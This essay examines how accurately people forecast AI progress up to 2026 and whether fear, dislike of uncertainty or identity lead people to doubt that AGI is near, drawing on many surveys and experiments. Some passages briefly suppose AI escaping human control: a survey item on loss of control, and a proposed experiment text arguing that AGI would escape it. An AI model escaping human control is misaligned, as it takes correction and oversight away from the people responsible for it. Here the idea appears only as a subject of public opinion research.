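| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The enthusiasts were fairly accurate about benchmarks, but they badly underestimated how much customers would spend and greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other respondents did, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

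Todd extends the comparison to October 2026 and finds that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred. On the LEAP panel, Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts, but AI reached 94% in September. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they passed $100 billion in July.

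The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI did so in September 2026, about 28 years early. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

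Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, and chose which forecasts to compare, so the comparison warrants some caution. But it includes Todd's own incorrect forecasts, and the size of the forecasting error in mathematics does not depend on who reports it. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

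Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers thought absurdly fast, was not far off. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario and found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as it predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%, a pace at which a development predicted for one year after the scenario's start would take 16 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

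### When company leaders and the public expected too much

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. The first forecast had not come true by September, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). The AI Forecast Ledger counts two other forecasts as misses. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Altman's forecast is hard to grade because he wrote only that this "may" happen.

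By August 2026, the site had settled five forecasts and found that only one, of a gold medal at the Olympiad, had come true. Five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. Nobody knows whether this correction for short-range claims also works for AGI, where most of the leaders' dates have not yet arrived and the definition is much looser.

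The American public once expected advanced AI sooner than the experts did. For GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 US adults in 2018 when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each one. The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Combining the answers by Grace and colleagues' method gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

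No machine meets this standard at the end of 2026, if only because so many jobs involve physical work. But a 50% forecast is never badly wrong, since its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, and the respondents' forecast for 2028 can't be scored yet. People also tend to answer "about 50%" when they have no idea. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the public expected slower progress than the experts did. The two surveys asked different questions, but together they make it hard to believe that ordinary people have a fixed tendency to doubt AI.

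### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated doubling, might explain why so many forecasts were too low. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people a rising series, such as yearly values of a pollution index, and asked them to estimate its value some years later by intuition.

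A yearly index in such a task might run 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the index would be about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Errors were larger when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth to participants beforehand did not help.

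METR's time horizon grows exponentially. If it starts at one hour and doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 6.7 times in two years and reaches about 100 hours. Someone who assumes that every 3.6 months adds one hour, as the first 3.6 months did, expects less than eight hours.

Todd admits to a related mistake about benchmarks. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated the first as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd is an experienced AI forecaster, so people who follow AI less closely presumably make this mistake more often.

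But exponential growth bias cannot explain all the errors. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, many respondents who explained their revenue forecasts said they had extended a trend of two- or threefold growth per year. They accounted for compound growth but underestimated the rate. Their forecasts were also too low partly because the starting figure, $4.7 billion, was outdated. Threefold growth from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion.

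Getting the growth rate wrong can distort a forecast as much as the bias does. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours in two years, but if it doubles every 3.6 months it grows to about 100, so two people who both do the arithmetic correctly can differ ninefold. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the two rates. They turned out too low, but it is hard to call that a bias.

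### Bias or caution?

Past disappointments influenced the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He says he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Hadshar quotes one team's written reasons, which contrasted recent trends with about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had overlooked the difficulties.

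In 2022 it was reasonable to start by expecting little change. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about elections, protests and prices over a year or two, where dramatic change is rare. The "no change" method succeeded in the same tournament, which shows how well that assumption often works. A forecaster can follow a good rule and still be wrong when something unusual happens, so a single wrong answer cannot show whether someone followed such a rule or refused to consider the evidence.

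How people respond to several surprises is more informative. A cautious forecaster whose predictions are repeatedly too low should raise the next one, whereas a biased forecaster may treat each surprise as an exception. The machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's contest improved after a year, and Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. The superforecasters' predictions in Steinhardt's contest were still too low in the second year, which looks more like bias, though it could also mean they paid little attention to AI. Neither contest measured what participants hoped or feared, so a persistent error is not evidence of a motive.

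Superforecasters as a group seem to have raised their estimates since 2022, when they gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would recognise AGI by 2050. The LEAP superforecasters' answers from spring 2026 imply about a 40% chance by 2047, under a demanding definition of AGI. The comparison is rough because the people and the questions were different. Still, a doubling is roughly what one would expect if cautious forecasters had changed their minds as the evidence came in.

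## Do fear of losing control and dislike of uncertainty produce doubt?

Some people may doubt that AGI is near because the idea frightens them. But fear can also make a danger seem more real. One person who finds a lump decides it is nothing and cancels the doctor's appointment, while another is certain it is cancer. The most frightened people should give the latest dates for AGI if fear of AI leads to denial, and the earliest if it makes AI seem more powerful.

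The studies so far don't fit well with the idea that people doubt AGI because they fear it. People who feel more threatened by AI tend to rate it as slightly more capable. The links are weak, though, and almost none of the studies measured when people expect AGI to arrive. Believing that AGI is near can also cause fear, so a link between fear and early predicted dates would not show that fear caused the predictions.

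### Turing's "heads in the sand" objection

Turing discussed an early version of the denial hypothesis in his 1950 paper on the imitation game. He described a "heads in the sand" response, in which people find the idea of a thinking machine dreadful and so hope it is impossible. He remarked that people seldom put it so openly, but he believed that it affected most of those who considered the subject. In his view, people like to think that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and they would prefer this superiority to be necessary because then humans could not lose their commanding position. He expected intellectuals to feel this strongly, since they value thinking more than others do.

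Turing did not think the argument was substantial enough to need refuting. He suggested that its supporters needed consolation instead, and that they might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing was right that being dreadful does not make an outcome impossible. But it may make the outcome less likely, because people try to prevent what they dread. Someone who expects governments to halt the development of AGI because it is dangerous has a respectable reason to predict a late date. Turing offered no evidence about how many sceptics were motivated by fear.

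### What the two theories predict

Compensatory control theory holds that people who feel they lack control turn to beliefs or institutions that make the world seem orderly. In the original experiments, the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues (2008) asked participants to recall a good event that they either had or had not controlled. Those who recalled an event they had not controlled then expressed more belief in God, but only when the question presented God as controlling events. Mood was unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups recalled something pleasant. In another experiment, a reminder of lacking control made people defend their social and political system more strongly.

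The theory has not held up well. Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018), a team that included Kay, repeated the experiment about God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no effect.

Even if the theory is correct, it does not predict when people will expect AGI. An accountant who feels powerless could find order in the belief that AI is a bubble about to burst, in the belief that the government has AI under control, or in a detailed story about AGI arriving in 2028 and what happens next. Only the belief in a bubble implies a late date. The theory more directly predicts that people who feel powerless will want strong institutions to manage AI.

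Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten US adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people who feel fully in charge of their own lives may want this too, so the figure does not test the theory.

Intolerance of uncertainty is a stable tendency to find uncertain situations threatening and hard to bear. Psychologists often measure it with a questionnaire of twelve statements, such as "I find it stressful not knowing what will happen in the future", which people rate from 1 (not at all characteristic of me) to 5 (very characteristic of me). Some statements concern prospective anxiety, which makes people look for information and try to predict what will happen. Others, such as "When it's time to act, uncertainty paralyses me", concern inhibitory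 anxiety, which makes people freeze.

People who dislike uncertainty might give narrower forecasts rather than later ones. In Scott Alexander's timeline, for example, the 25% and 75% dates are 18 years apart. Someone who finds such a range unbearable could decide that AGI will arrive in 2028, or that it will not come in their lifetime. If equal numbers chose each answer, researchers who compared only average dates could miss the effect.

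Prospective and inhibitory anxiety might also have opposite effects. People with prospective anxiety may read a great deal about AI and learn how fast it has improved, while those with inhibitory anxiety may avoid the subject and keep believing whatever date for AGI they first heard.

### Do people fear AI more when it acts on its own?

Most experiments in this area vary how independent a machine seems and measure how people feel about it. Złotowski and colleagues (2017) found that people who saw supposedly autonomous robots considered robots more threatening than did people who saw robots under human control. Stein and colleagues (2019) linked aversion to autonomous technology to a lack of control over the situation and to worries about human uniqueness.

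In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) studied belief in AI conspiracy theories, such as the idea that governments and companies use AI to monitor everyone, or that AI itself collects information to control humanity. In three experiments, participants read about an imaginary AI, either a shopping assistant or a banking chatbot. Some read that it needed users' input, and others that it could work without their input. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed in conspiracies involving this AI and how much such technology made them fear for society.

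| Experiment | Participants | Conspiracy belief, low → high autonomy | Threat to society, low → high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant, US | 400 | 2.83 → 3.74 | 2.66 → 3.31 |
| Banking chatbot, US | 400 | 2.59 → 3.13 | 2.98 → 3.19 |
| Shopping assistant, US and China | 797 | 2.73 → 3.43 | 2.76 → 3.24 |

Reading about a more autonomous AI increased conspiracy beliefs by about 0.35 to 0.6 of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The effect on perceived threat was smaller, at 0.1 to 0.4. Most participants stayed below the middle of the scale even when they read about the more autonomous AI. In the shopping experiments, autonomy seemed to increase conspiracy beliefs partly by making participants feel that society was under threat. This did not seem to happen in the banking experiment.

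These experiments show that believing a machine is independent can cause fear, but not how that fear affects beliefs about AI's capabilities. The descriptions also raised privacy questions, so participants may have feared for their personal data rather than feared losing control of AI.

Zhao and colleagues measured feelings of control more directly in a survey of 300 Americans. They tested whether these feelings explained why people who saw AI as more autonomous also believed more in conspiracies. Powerlessness explained none of the link once they took other feelings into account. Lack of control explained a little of it, and threat to society explained more than three times as much. The average score for powerlessness was 1.98 out of 7, so most participants hardly felt powerless.

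The same survey contains a rough test of whether feeling powerless makes people deny what AI can do, though Zhao and colleagues did not design it as one. Participants rated several aspects of AI's intelligence, including how its ability to solve problems compared with humans'. Those who felt more powerless rated AI as slightly more intelligent, whereas denial would have led them to rate it lower. The correlation was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.19 both between lack of control and AI's rated intelligence, and between powerlessness and seeing AI as autonomous. These relationships are weak and concern AI in general, not dates for AGI, but they are some evidence against denial.

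### Does dislike of uncertainty make people fear AI?

People who dislike uncertainty tend to be slightly more afraid of AI. In *From Locus of Control to Fear*, Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,849 people in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine in July 2023. Participants rated how much they feared things such as robots that can make their own decisions. Fear had a correlation of 0.24 with prospective anxiety and 0.20 with inhibitory anxiety, the two measures of dislike of uncertainty. Squaring these correlations shows that each kind of anxiety accounts for only about 4% to 6% of the differences in fear.

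Kerbage and colleagues also measured locus of control, which is how far people think that they, rather than fate or other people, determine what happens to them. After adjusting for country, gender and other factors, they found no direct link between locus of control and fear of AI. People who felt in charge of their lives had more prospective anxiety, which was in turn linked to slightly more fear of AI, perhaps because people who think they can prepare for the future spend more time worrying about it.

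This result is weak evidence that control does not matter, because the questionnaire measured it badly. Only two statements covered the belief that outside forces are in charge, and their reliability was 0.45, where 1 would be perfect. Poor measurement makes correlations look smaller than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This gives 0.11 / √(0.45 × 0.77), or about 0.19, close to the figures for anxiety. The participants were also mostly women, had an average age of 21 and came from the researchers' extended social networks, so they may not resemble other people in their countries.

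Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students*, found a stronger link, a correlation of 0.39, between intolerance of uncertainty and anxiety about AI among 2,176 graduate students in China. But students who disliked uncertainty were also much more stressed in general (a correlation of 0.61), and stressed students were more anxious about AI (0.40). Among students with the same level of stress, these figures imply a correlation of only about 0.20. Much of the apparent fear of AI may therefore come from people who are anxious about many things.

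Feeling that AI is out of one's control seems to matter too. In *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, Liang and Du (2026) surveyed 548 humanities and social science students in China and found that those who thought AI-related changes were beyond their control felt more threatened. This link was weaker than the one between feeling threatened and having too much work, which again suggests that general strain affects how people see AI.

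This survey's measure of threat included the statement that AI may reduce the student's future employment and career opportunities, which is partly a forecast. Students who felt helpless agreed more with such statements, whereas denial would have led them to reject them.

In the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) offers an explanation that fits these findings. People with a low tolerance of uncertainty tend to interpret uncertain events as catastrophes, so vague warnings about AI may become vivid to them. Jo also cautions that little is known about what causes what. All three surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether anxiety came before or after beliefs about AI.

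The evidence conflicts on whether people who know more about AI fear it less, as we would expect if fear came mainly from not understanding it. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a March survey of 1,397 US adults, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But Germans who felt more able to understand and use AI saw less risk in it.

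### Do people think that bad outcomes are unlikely?

The German result comes from the survey that best separates beliefs from feelings, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). Each of the 1,100 participants rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. For each statement, they marked whether it would happen and, separately, whether it was positive or negative. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

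| In ten years, AI ... | Will it happen? | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | −66.1 |
| destroys many jobs | +45.7 | −33.5 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +29.5 | −14.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −45.8 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| threatens my professional future | −17.8 | −27.7 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −43.4 |
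| creates many jobs | −30.5 | −4.9 |
| helps us to have better relationships | −46.3 | −31.6 |

These numbers are average ratings, not probabilities or percentages of people. Respondents chose from six answers, the middle two of which correspond to −20 and +20. The score of +18.1 for loss of control therefore means that respondents leaned slightly, on average, towards thinking it would happen. They leaned about as far towards thinking that humanity would not be destroyed.

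Brauner and colleagues found almost no relationship across the 71 statements between how good people thought an outcome was and how likely they thought it, with a correlation of 0.05. If people refused to believe in what they disliked, they would have thought bad outcomes less likely than good ones. People disliked misuse by criminals more than any other outcome, yet they considered it the second most likely. They disliked the loss of human control about as much as the destruction of humanity, but thought loss of control considerably more likely. Something other than dislike must explain that difference, and the obvious candidate is that AI could escape human control without killing everyone.

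The comparison across statements covers only 71 of them, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.28, and a modest tendency to believe in pleasant outcomes could have gone unnoticed. The comparison is also limited because the statements differ in how likely they are to come true. Criminals already misuse AI, for example, and almost anyone would expect them to still be doing so in ten years, even someone inclined to believe in pleasant outcomes.

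Comparing people is more informative, because it shows whether those who see more danger in AI expect less of it. People who saw AI as riskier thought the statements slightly more likely to come true (a correlation of 0.21). Those who thought the statements more likely to come true also saw more benefits in AI (0.14), but liked it neither more nor less overall. This would make sense if some people think AI will be more powerful than others do, and therefore expect both more risks and more benefits.

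Brauner and colleagues came closest to measuring timelines, because they asked about a fixed ten-year period. The average respondent leaned towards thinking AI would be more intelligent than humans by about 2034, even though respondents saw this as bad. But "more intelligent than humans" is not a definition of AGI, and ten years is twice the period that counts as near-term.

### What do polls about worry measure?

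Many Americans worry that AI might threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% had this concern in September 2026. In the same month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw such a risk.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which far fewer people, 27%, thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. This is consistent with the 73%, because even someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% would have good reason to be concerned.

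Belief in extinction also seems to have little effect on what people care about. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, including about 2% who also thought extinction likely. Another 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Some of those who expected extinction but did not name AI may have suppressed their fear while keeping the belief, which is the opposite of what Turing described. Others may have ticked "likely" without thinking much about it, or believed that politicians could do nothing.

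Survey answers about the pace of AI reveal little about when people expect AGI, because a person could give the same answers whatever date they expected. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of adults were concerned about AI, and 51% thought it was developing faster than they had expected, while 8% thought it was slower. The more worried groups were also more often surprised by the speed. Among women, 44% were very concerned and 56% thought AI was moving faster than expected, compared with 32% and 45% of men. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very concerned (49% to 28%) and to be surprised by the speed (58% to 51%). If fear led people to deny AI's progress,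 the more worried groups would tend to be surprised less often. But these are figures for whole groups, and the people who were very concerned were not necessarily the ones who were surprised.

Answers about jobs provide the best evidence for denial in these polls. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Germans also expected AI to destroy many jobs but not to threaten their own careers. People may find it easier to accept a danger when it affects somebody else.

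But there are more innocent explanations. If AI destroyed a tenth of all jobs, nine workers in ten would keep theirs. More than a fifth of the German respondents had already retired, so AI was unlikely to threaten their careers. And some people do expect to lose out. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could "just see" self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night.

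Worry about AI has not kept pace with its abilities. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It was still 52% in June 2026, although AI had improved enormously. Perhaps most people did not notice the improvement, or did not think it changed much. This would fit the LEAP survey, which found that the public's expectations for AI in 2040 barely moved between 2025 and 2026. A poll that asks people to weigh concern against excitement could also miss a rise in both.

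### How could researchers test for denial?

Most of these studies measure fear, threat or acceptance once and do not include a question about when AGI will arrive. Even regular polls tend to cover fear and expectations separately. Our World in Data (2026) tracks two recurring YouGov surveys, one on whether American workers worry about automation and the other on whether Americans think robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Comparing the two trends cannot show whether the people who worry most are the ones who doubt that robots will surpass us.

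Asking the same people how much they fear AGI and when they expect it would help, but it would not be enough, because denial could lower estimates even if frightened people gave earlier dates. Suppose the evidence alone would lead someone to put the chance of near-term AGI at *e*, but they actually put it at *b*. Their fear is *k* times *b*, and denial lowers their estimate by *d* times their fear. Then *b* = *e* − *dkb*, which gives *b* = *e* / (1 + *dk*). If *dk* is 0.5, a person whose evidence supports 60% believes 40%, and a person whose evidence supports 30% believes 20%. Denial has cut both estimates by a third, but the person who believes 40% is still more frightened, so fear and belief would rise together in a survey.

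To detect denial, researchers would have to change people's fear without changing the evidence. They could give several thousand adults the same account of what AI can do and how quickly it has improved. Half would then read an expert's argument that AGI would probably escape human control, and half would read one that people could reliably shut it down. Everyone would estimate the probability that AGI, defined in the same words, will exist by 2031, and the years by which they see a 25% and a 75% chance of it. If fear leads to denial, those who read the frightening argument should give lower probabilities than the others, whereas the opposite theory predicts higher ones. If participants had filled in the uncertainty questionnaire a week earlier, researchers could also check whether those who dislike uncertainty gave years that were closer together.

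The experiment should also vary whether people feel able to do anything about the danger. Witte and Allen (2000) combined many studies of frightening health messages and found that people reacted most defensively when a message frightened them but gave them little confidence that they could protect themselves. Half of each group could read about practical steps, such as retraining or supporting a particular law. If fear causes denial, it should do so mainly among people who have not read about these steps.

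Two details could make the result misleading. An AI that escapes human control seems more capable than one with a reliable off switch, so the frightening text might raise forecasts even if fear had no effect. Another pair of texts could avoid this by describing equally capable machines and changing only whether the profits go to everyone or to a few owners. Frightened participants might also give later dates because they expect governments to intervene, which would be a reasonable inference rather than denial. The question should therefore ask them to assume that no government stops the work.

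Such an experiment would be large but affordable. If people's probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, about 560 people in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Testing whether practical steps change the effect of fear by 5 points would take about 4,500 people in all. An effect much smaller than 5 points might be real, but it could not explain why some people put the chance of AGI by 2031 at 10% and others at 60%.

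## How do human, professional and political identities shape views of AI?

People who do not fear AGI may still dislike the idea because it makes something they are proud of seem less special. A novelist might feel this as a human being, a pilot as a member of a skilled profession, and a socialist as an opponent of the companies that build AI. Experiments show that identity affects what people value in humans and in art. American liberals are also now considerably more worried about AI than conservatives are. Few researchers have studied whether identity affects what people think AI can do or when they expect AGI, so those effects are much less clear.

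### The AI effect

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people often sounded defensive about the news. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that people would start talking about what AI could not yet do. Psychologists have long argued that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. Santoro and Monin wondered whether AI had become a rival group and people would respond by changing their idea of what it means to be human.

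The paper reports five studies with 5,111 people in all. In the first, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 traits. They rated humans higher on every trait. The gap was small for ten "shared" traits, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as holding beliefs, feeling love and having a sense of humour.

In the second study, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each trait was to being human. People who read about AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential than people who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect.

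In the remaining studies, Santoro and Monin tested other explanations. They examined whether people react this way whenever they think of something non-human in human terms, even if it is not a machine, and whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and behaved accordingly. They still found the effect. In the final study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it, so the effect did not depend on the details of one article.

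The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the shared traits, but people did not. Participants who had just read about clever machines still thought logic was just as essential to being human. They gave extra weight to love, humour and morality, but showed no sign of thinking that logic and language count for little, which someone would have to argue to deny that machines are intelligent. A machine could match skilled humans across most cognitive tasks without feeling love, so a person could show the AI effect strongly and still expect AGI by 2030.

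The effect may not come from feeling threatened. Reading about AI may draw attention to whatever still sets humans apart, even in a reader who is delighted by the news, just as someone describing their house will mention its red door if every other house in the street has a blue one.

The participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. In a summary for the psychology society SPSP, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use these tools routinely still feel threatened. Some traits listed in the study as distinctively human may now seem shared with AI. Personality was on that list, and many users would say that a chatbot has one.

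### Does an AI label spoil a painting?

*Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) describes four experiments in which Kobe Millet and colleagues studied how people judge what machines produce. Participants compared two works. The researchers told them that a human had made one and AI the other, but in fact both were by humans or both were by AI. In the first experiment, 206 Dutch students compared two pieces of music by AI. In the second, 298 people in the UK compared two paintings by humans, and in the third, another 404 people compared two paintings by an AI system. In the fourth, 800 people judged posters.

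In every experiment, people felt less awe at work labelled as AI. They also rated it as less creative where the researchers asked about creativity, and in the last experiment they were less inclined to buy it. In the third experiment, the label reduced awe only among people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring belief that creativity is uniquely human. In the fourth, the bias was again stronger among people with this belief.

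Awe and willingness to buy reflect how much people like a work, and people can reasonably like a work less after learning who made it. A perfect forgery of a Vermeer sells for far less than a real one, though the forger's skill is not in doubt. The creativity ratings are closer to a judgement of ability. People who rate a painting lower because it is labelled as AI-made will underrate AI whenever they know it did the work, especially if they already think machines cannot be creative. However, Millet and colleagues measured this belief without trying to change it, so they could not show that it caused the bias.

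### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

For decades, people have accused critics of AI of moving the goalposts, or raising the standard for intelligence after a machine has met the earlier one. In her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck observed that each time a program managed something such as playing good draughts, critics replied that this was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had already defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet." Monin told Simmons that he still hears people dismiss each new advance as mere mimicry and pattern matching, though humans also learn by imitation.

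Many writers also use the name "AI effect" for this pattern, which is different from what Santoro and Monin found. Tesler's remark implies that people will stop valuing logic once machines are good at it, but Santoro and Monin's participants did not stop valuing it.

The obvious reply is that a machine's success can show that the test was bad. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match a year later. It won by examining up to 200 million positions a second, and it could not play draughts. Hofstadter concluded that he had been wrong to think chess required thought. If he had kept his original standard, he would have had to call a chess machine generally intelligent.

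Hofstadter had published his guess 17 years earlier, so everyone could see that he had changed his mind. His reason also didn't depend on disliking the result, since anyone could check that Deep Blue only played chess. A critic who names the standard only after a machine has met the last one gives readers no such evidence. The critic would do better to write, for example: "If an AI keeps a small firm's accounts for a year without help, and the auditors find no more errors than usual, I will raise my probability of AGI by 2031 from 10% to 30%." Readers could then check whether the critic does so.

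Probability theory also requires a critic who would count an AI's failure at a task as evidence against AGI to count its success as evidence for AGI. Suppose that in 2024 a critic put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20%, and the chance that AI would prove a famous theorem by the end of 2026 at 30%. The critic also said that failure to prove one would lower the chance of AGI to 14%. The two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each was, have to average 20%. Success must therefore raise the chance of AGI to 34%, because 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%.

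Finding out how the machine succeeded can shrink this increase or reverse it, as learning about Deep Blue's method did for Hofstadter. But a critic who expected to explain away every success like this should not have counted failure as evidence against AGI in the first place.

Critics can seem to move the goalposts as a group even when none of them has changed their mind. If one person thought in 1990 that chess required intelligence, and another thinks in 2026 that running a business does, the standard seems to have risen even though the two people just disagree.

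Other critics have kept the same standard for years, but no machine could meet it by performing better. The linguist Emily Bender thinks a model trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning, according to Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. Better models have not changed this view. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the field's name was a marketing term from the start. Bender's position is consistent, but it does not address when machines will match skilled humans at their work.

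People who believe AGI is near can also change their definition to fit their forecast. A company head who forecast AGI by 2026 could claim success by choosing a weaker definition as the deadline approaches. Both believers and sceptics can avoid this problem by stating their definition along with their forecast.

### Do professionals resist AI that can do their work?

Pilots seem to dislike AI more than students do. In *When self-control is no longer a protective factor*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 179 university students, 76 airline pilots and 34 flight instructors in China to rate statements such as "I think it is bad to rely too much on artificial intelligence". On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores are more negative, the students averaged 3.35, the pilots 3.86 and the instructors 4.16.

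Long and colleagues focused mainly on self-control. They found that students with more of it had less negative attitudes to AI, but found no clear link among pilots or instructors. They suggest that self-control helps students calm their anxiety about a new technology, but helps pilots stay alert to risk. They acknowledge that this is a guess, because they measured neither anxiety nor alertness. With only 34 instructors, they could also have missed a weak or moderate link in that group.

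The differences in attitude may have little to do with professional identity. The instructors were twice as old as the students on average, and almost all the pilots and instructors were men, whereas most of the students were women. Pilots also have a good practical reason to think that relying too much on AI is bad, since they are responsible for the passengers' lives if it fails. A pilot who holds this view may still think AI flies extremely well.

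Occupation can also influence people's beliefs about AI when AI doesn't obviously threaten their jobs. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public*, a survey of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents, found that politicians most often expected AI to complement workers, while the public was more likely to expect it to replace them. The gap remained after adjusting for differences in the make-up of the two groups. These beliefs are about what AI will do, but a politician who expects AI to help workers may think it either more or less capable than a voter who expects it to replace them.

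AI now does much of programmers' work. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, many Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a few years, so people do not always deny that AI can match their skills. However, people who build AI may take pride in its success even when it makes their own skills less valuable, so a programmer at a bank might feel differently.

Professionals' opinions of AI may reflect pride or expertise, and it is hard to tell which just by asking them. A radiologist who complains that AI reads scans badly may be defending the profession, or may have noticed errors that nobody else would see. The method from the art experiments could separate the two. If radiologists rated the same report lower when it was labelled as AI-written, they would be judging more than its quality. If they rated it equally low without the label, their complaint would probably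 be fair.

### Why was AI slow to divide the parties?

Until recently, American attitudes to AI had little to do with party. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In earlier years, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats. Clearer Thinking, which makes tools to improve people's reasoning, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

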